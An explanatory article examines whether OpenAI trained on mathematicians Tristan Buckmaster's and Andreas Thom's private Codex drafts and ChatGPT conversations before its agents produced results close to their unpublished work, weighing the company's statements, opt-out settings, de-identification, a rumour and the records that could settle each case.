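In 2026 two mathematicians asked OpenAI whether it had trained on material they had entered into its products. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University asked about drafts he had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Andreas Thom of the Technical University of Dresden asked about his conversations with ChatGPT. In both cases OpenAI had just used a model to solve a problem close to the mathematician's own unpublished work. A complete training record could have answered their questions. Neither man claims to know that OpenAI used his data.

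### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out their motion.

Buckmaster worked on such questions for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, in what Buckmaster calls a purely personal collaboration. According to Willison, they used Claude and Codex extensively and had their breakthrough on August 15. They proved that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Buckmaster says they put all their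 drafts into Codex throughout the project.

On August 28, OpenAI began training the model it later used. On September 1, it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved and set the model to work on all the unsolved ones. The model ran as many agents at once, and the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that a blowup can happen with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and had Codex combine the most useful ideas from different groups. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up under a smooth force.

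Buckmaster learned of this in two calls with OpenAI staff on September 6. He asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. They told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. The next day he wrote in a public statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone. Wu (2026), in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise*, points out that OpenAI's reply was the only evidence available to Buckmaster.

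### Thom and the non-sofic group

Thom's case began earlier, on August 1, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, which was still in development. One concerned groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. The rotations of a cube, for example, form a group. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that at least one is not. Howlett writes in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from two papers Thom had co-authored, published in 2016 and 2019.

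Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing a related problem with ChatGPT, along with extensions of Thom's work with the mathematician Gábor Kun. After the announcement, he wrote to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether those conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, which quotes his posts at length. Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

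Thom had wondered how the model learned his techniques in such detail, since most researchers thought another route, through quantum games, was more promising. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he had also switched off training on his chats on June 29. That was only a month before the announcement, and OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so his earlier ones remained available for training. The opt-out also would not have covered anything his colleague typed into a separate account.

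Thom made the exchange public in September, after OpenAI had published its account of the Navier–Stokes proof. In that account, OpenAI distinguished between accessing user data and training on it. Thom objected that he had made the same distinction in his email and that Sellke's answer had erased it. He called the answer "plainly dishonest".

The evidence doesn't establish that. Sellke's sentence can be read as denying both access and training, and both denials may be true. But he could have known that only by checking Thom's settings or the data that went into Astra, and he doesn't mention a check in his reply. OpenAI's later caveat shows that the company knew of a possibility the reply had not addressed, but it doesn't show that the reply was false, because it concerned other people's data and another model. OpenAI had no immediate comment when The Verge asked about Thom's posts, according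 to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026).

### What each of OpenAI's answers covers

OpenAI gave four different answers across the two cases. The table shows whose data each answer covers, for what period, and how the data might have helped.

| Answer | Data | Period | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellke's reply to Thom | Thom's conversations with ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated; denies whatever Thom had asked about |
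| Public account, September 8 | Any specific user's data | The work on the problem | Denies access |
| Same account, September 8 | De-identified data from Buckmaster's and Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products | No limit | Cannot rule out that it improved the models, but thinks it unlikely |
| Statement to the press, September 9 and 11 | Buckmaster's Codex prompts | The last two months | Denies influence of any kind, including through training |

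OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work "through any means" before the pair released it, a denial that would cover a forwarded email as well as a chat log. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

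But OpenAI's denial covers only access to user data "in order to solve this problem". If one of the ChatGPT contractors Cox described had rated one of the pair's conversations in the spring, the purpose would not have been to solve Navier–Stokes, but the rating could still have reached a later model through training. Nothing suggests this happened, and Brown's remark would rule it out if he meant it to cover contractors and the whole year.

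OpenAI's concession about de-identified data is broader and covers both mathematicians, all of the company's products and the whole period of their project. According to Wu, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also confirmed that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every LLM company does the same. Chen was describing general practice, not Buckmaster's sessions. Whether OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on those sessions depends partly on whether Buckmaster and Alpöge had personal or business accounts, which is not public.

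OpenAI may have been unable to rule this out partly because it de-identifies chats. According to a summary of its privacy practices, the company disconnects chats from the user's account before using them, so it would have to search for Buckmaster's text.

De-identification does little to protect what a mathematician cares about. Thom wrote that removing a name "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea", and he is right, since tools such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter don't mask lemmas. In a small field, an unusual argument may even identify its author to colleagues. Removing the name would also keep a reader from learning that a proof was Thom's, which is close to the opposite of what he wanted.

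On the evening of September 9 OpenAI went further, telling The New York Times, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have affected the system "in any way, including training". Australia's ABC published the same sentence two days later. On Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the statement covered only two months and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it had previously been unable to rule out.

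The two statements are compatible. If the newest user data in the model's training came from before early July, two months before September 9, OpenAI could be certain about later prompts and still unsure about earlier ones. Someone may have checked the dates the day after the announcement. A business account or an opt-out would also have kept the prompts out of training, but neither would explain the two-month limit unless Buckmaster had changed his plan or settings in July. A cut-off date is therefore the most likely basis for the claim, though the statement doesn't give one.

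The denial is valuable because the two months it covers include the breakthrough of August 15. It leaves out most of the year in which the pair worked through the literature and developed their approach. It is also narrower than the concession it followed, since it mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's, and Codex but not ChatGPT. A coding agent also reads files that nobody types, and it is unclear whether "prompts" includes those.

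### What the drafts could have contributed

The mid-August drafts could have influenced the model only if OpenAI selected them, prepared them and trained on them within three weeks. Cursor's five-hour updates show that a company can work that fast, but OpenAI has flatly denied any influence from this period. The earlier drafts are the more plausible source.

The drafts would also have been easier for a model to retain than a single chat like Marta Lind's. Two people who put every draft into Codex for most of a year would submit the same definitions and lemmas many times in slightly different wording. Deduplication would probably leave many of these versions in the training data.

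Even so, the drafts can't have contained the result. The pair had not solved Navier–Stokes, and their Euler blowup required an outside force, which OpenAI's agents didn't need. The agents' theorem is stronger in that respect, because zero counts as a smooth force. Training on the drafts could have passed on only a method, or a slight bias toward one kind of construction.

OpenAI's argument that the proofs "differ significantly" is good evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against the influence of a method, because a model can apply a method to a different problem and produce a proof that looks nothing like the source. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*), but Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. Both sides have now published their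 proofs, so specialists in fluid equations can settle the disagreement without OpenAI's help.

Buckmaster became suspicious for a more specific reason when he heard that OpenAI's blowup was forced, because almost nobody else he knew of was working with smooth forces. He doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that direction within days. But *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the official statement of the prize problem offers four ways to resolve it, two of which allow a smooth force. OpenAI says it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents. If so, that explains why agents worked on the forced version, but it may not explain how they found their construction.

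### Published work and independent discovery

Much of that construction has a public source. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building blowups with rough forces, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea behind his and Alpöge's work. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's paper also places its proof in a line of research that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The agents could read published papers in their stored copy of the internet. Two teams that start from the same papers may well reach similar arguments, so a resemblance between the proofs would not show that one came from the other team's drafts.

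Published work explains even more of Thom's case, because the two papers behind the key step were his own. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on his work with Kun. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that the result was less novel than it first appeared. Astra had combined ideas from the existing literature.

Thom's surprise at the model's route is still evidence that the model trained on his chats, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a model that had never trained on them would take the Kun–Thom route 20% of the time, and one that had would take it 60% of the time. Seeing the model take that route would then triple the odds that it had trained on them, so someone who began by thinking this 5% likely should now think it about 14% likely. The 20% is a guess and could easily be higher. OpenAI put the token cost of all ten results at $2,000, so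 trying a route that experts considered unpromising would have cost very little, whereas a mathematician might risk years on it.

A step in the proof that appeared in Thom's chats but in no published paper would be much stronger evidence. Thom is best placed to find one, since he studied the proof closely enough to post a summary of it for other mathematicians. In the posts that The CyberSec Guru and Notebookcheck describe, he identifies no such step and does not claim to have conclusive evidence.

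These explanations still require some independent discovery, because a model has to turn published ideas into a theorem that their authors had not reached. OpenAI's agents evidently could do this, since they proved the unforced Euler result, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced. Bubeck says nobody on OpenAI's team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. That makes it less likely that an employee steered the agents with an idea picked up elsewhere, although employees did decide which problems got more agents.

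### The rumour

OpenAI began its attempt because of a rumour, as both its account and Altman confirm. The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn this on the call. Even so, the rumour led OpenAI, which had a powerful new model, to think such problems might now be within reach.

Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents searching until they find it. He estimates that the tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would have cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. If a company values a solution at $100 million, a search at that price is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 15%. A rumour that raises the company's estimate of that chance from 5% to 30% would therefore be enough to start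 the search, even if the company has seen no part of anyone's proof.

The new model's performance gave OpenAI a second reason to try these problems, so it might have done so later even without any rumour. But a delay of a few weeks can decide who finishes first.

Accounts differ on how much the rumour revealed. OpenAI says it heard only that two prize problems had been resolved. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached the company. If those tips mentioned smooth forces, OpenAI could have learned the direction of the work from gossip, which would not appear in any training record. OpenAI's statement that its researchers had not seen the pair's work would still be literally true, because they would have heard about the method without seeing a draft.

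Wu advises researchers to keep their most valuable unpublished work on their own machines and to send a commercial model an abstract question instead of a whole draft. Following this advice would have prevented Buckmaster's question about training, but it would not have stopped people from spreading the rumour. It would also have limited the help he got from the models. By his own account, working with them let a mathematician do in a month what he and Alpöge had done.

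The rumour explains when OpenAI began, and published work explains much of what its agents and Astra did. Training on anybody's drafts or chats isn't needed to explain anything known so far, but public evidence doesn't rule it out, at least for the pair's work before July and Thom's chats before June 29.

### The records that would decide each case

OpenAI holds nearly all the records that could settle what remains.

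| Record | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Thom |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and settings, with dates | Whether OpenAI could train on each man's Codex sessions | Whether it could train on his chats before June 29, and on his colleague's |
| Date of the newest user data in each training set | Whether a cut-off explains the two-month limit | Whether Astra's training data included the relevant months |
| Search of the training data, including synthetic text and ratings | Whether the drafts, or anything made from them, entered training | The same for the conversations |
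| Logs of the run that found the proof | What the agents read, and what Codex passed between groups | Whether Astra could retrieve any chats |
| Internal messages | What the rumour said about the method | What Sellke checked before he replied |

The settings are the easiest to check, and the mathematicians may be able to supply part of that record. If all the sessions ran under a business plan that had not opted in, they could have entered training only through a breach of OpenAI's policy. If they ran on personal accounts with training switched on, OpenAI was free to train on them. TNW also asks for the plans and for the agents' logs. Those logs could be used to check the denial of access, but not to establish whether the sessions were used in training.

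OpenAI could clear up several of the disputed points by publishing the date of the most recent user data in the model's training. Anyone could then judge the two-month statement, and the company would not expose any other customer. Thom has similarly asked OpenAI to disclose the datasets and model versions involved, the privacy settings in force, and what it means by de-identified data derived from usage.

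Several models' training data would need checking. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the internal model partway through the effort, so data could have entered during that additional training. The model behind Codex, which combined the agents' ideas, has its own training history, as do any earlier models whose outputs were used to train the internal model.

The drafts would be easier to search for than Marta's recipe, because they contain hundreds of pages of distinctive notation and the mathematicians can give OpenAI or an auditor the exact text, with dates. A match would prove that the drafts were in the training data, but showing that they helped would still require comparing the model with one trained without them.

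OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used, and later the proof. The prompts could show whether staff had passed on a hint about smooth forces. But prompts don't show what a model was trained on, so reading them would not answer the question Buckmaster asked twice on September 6.
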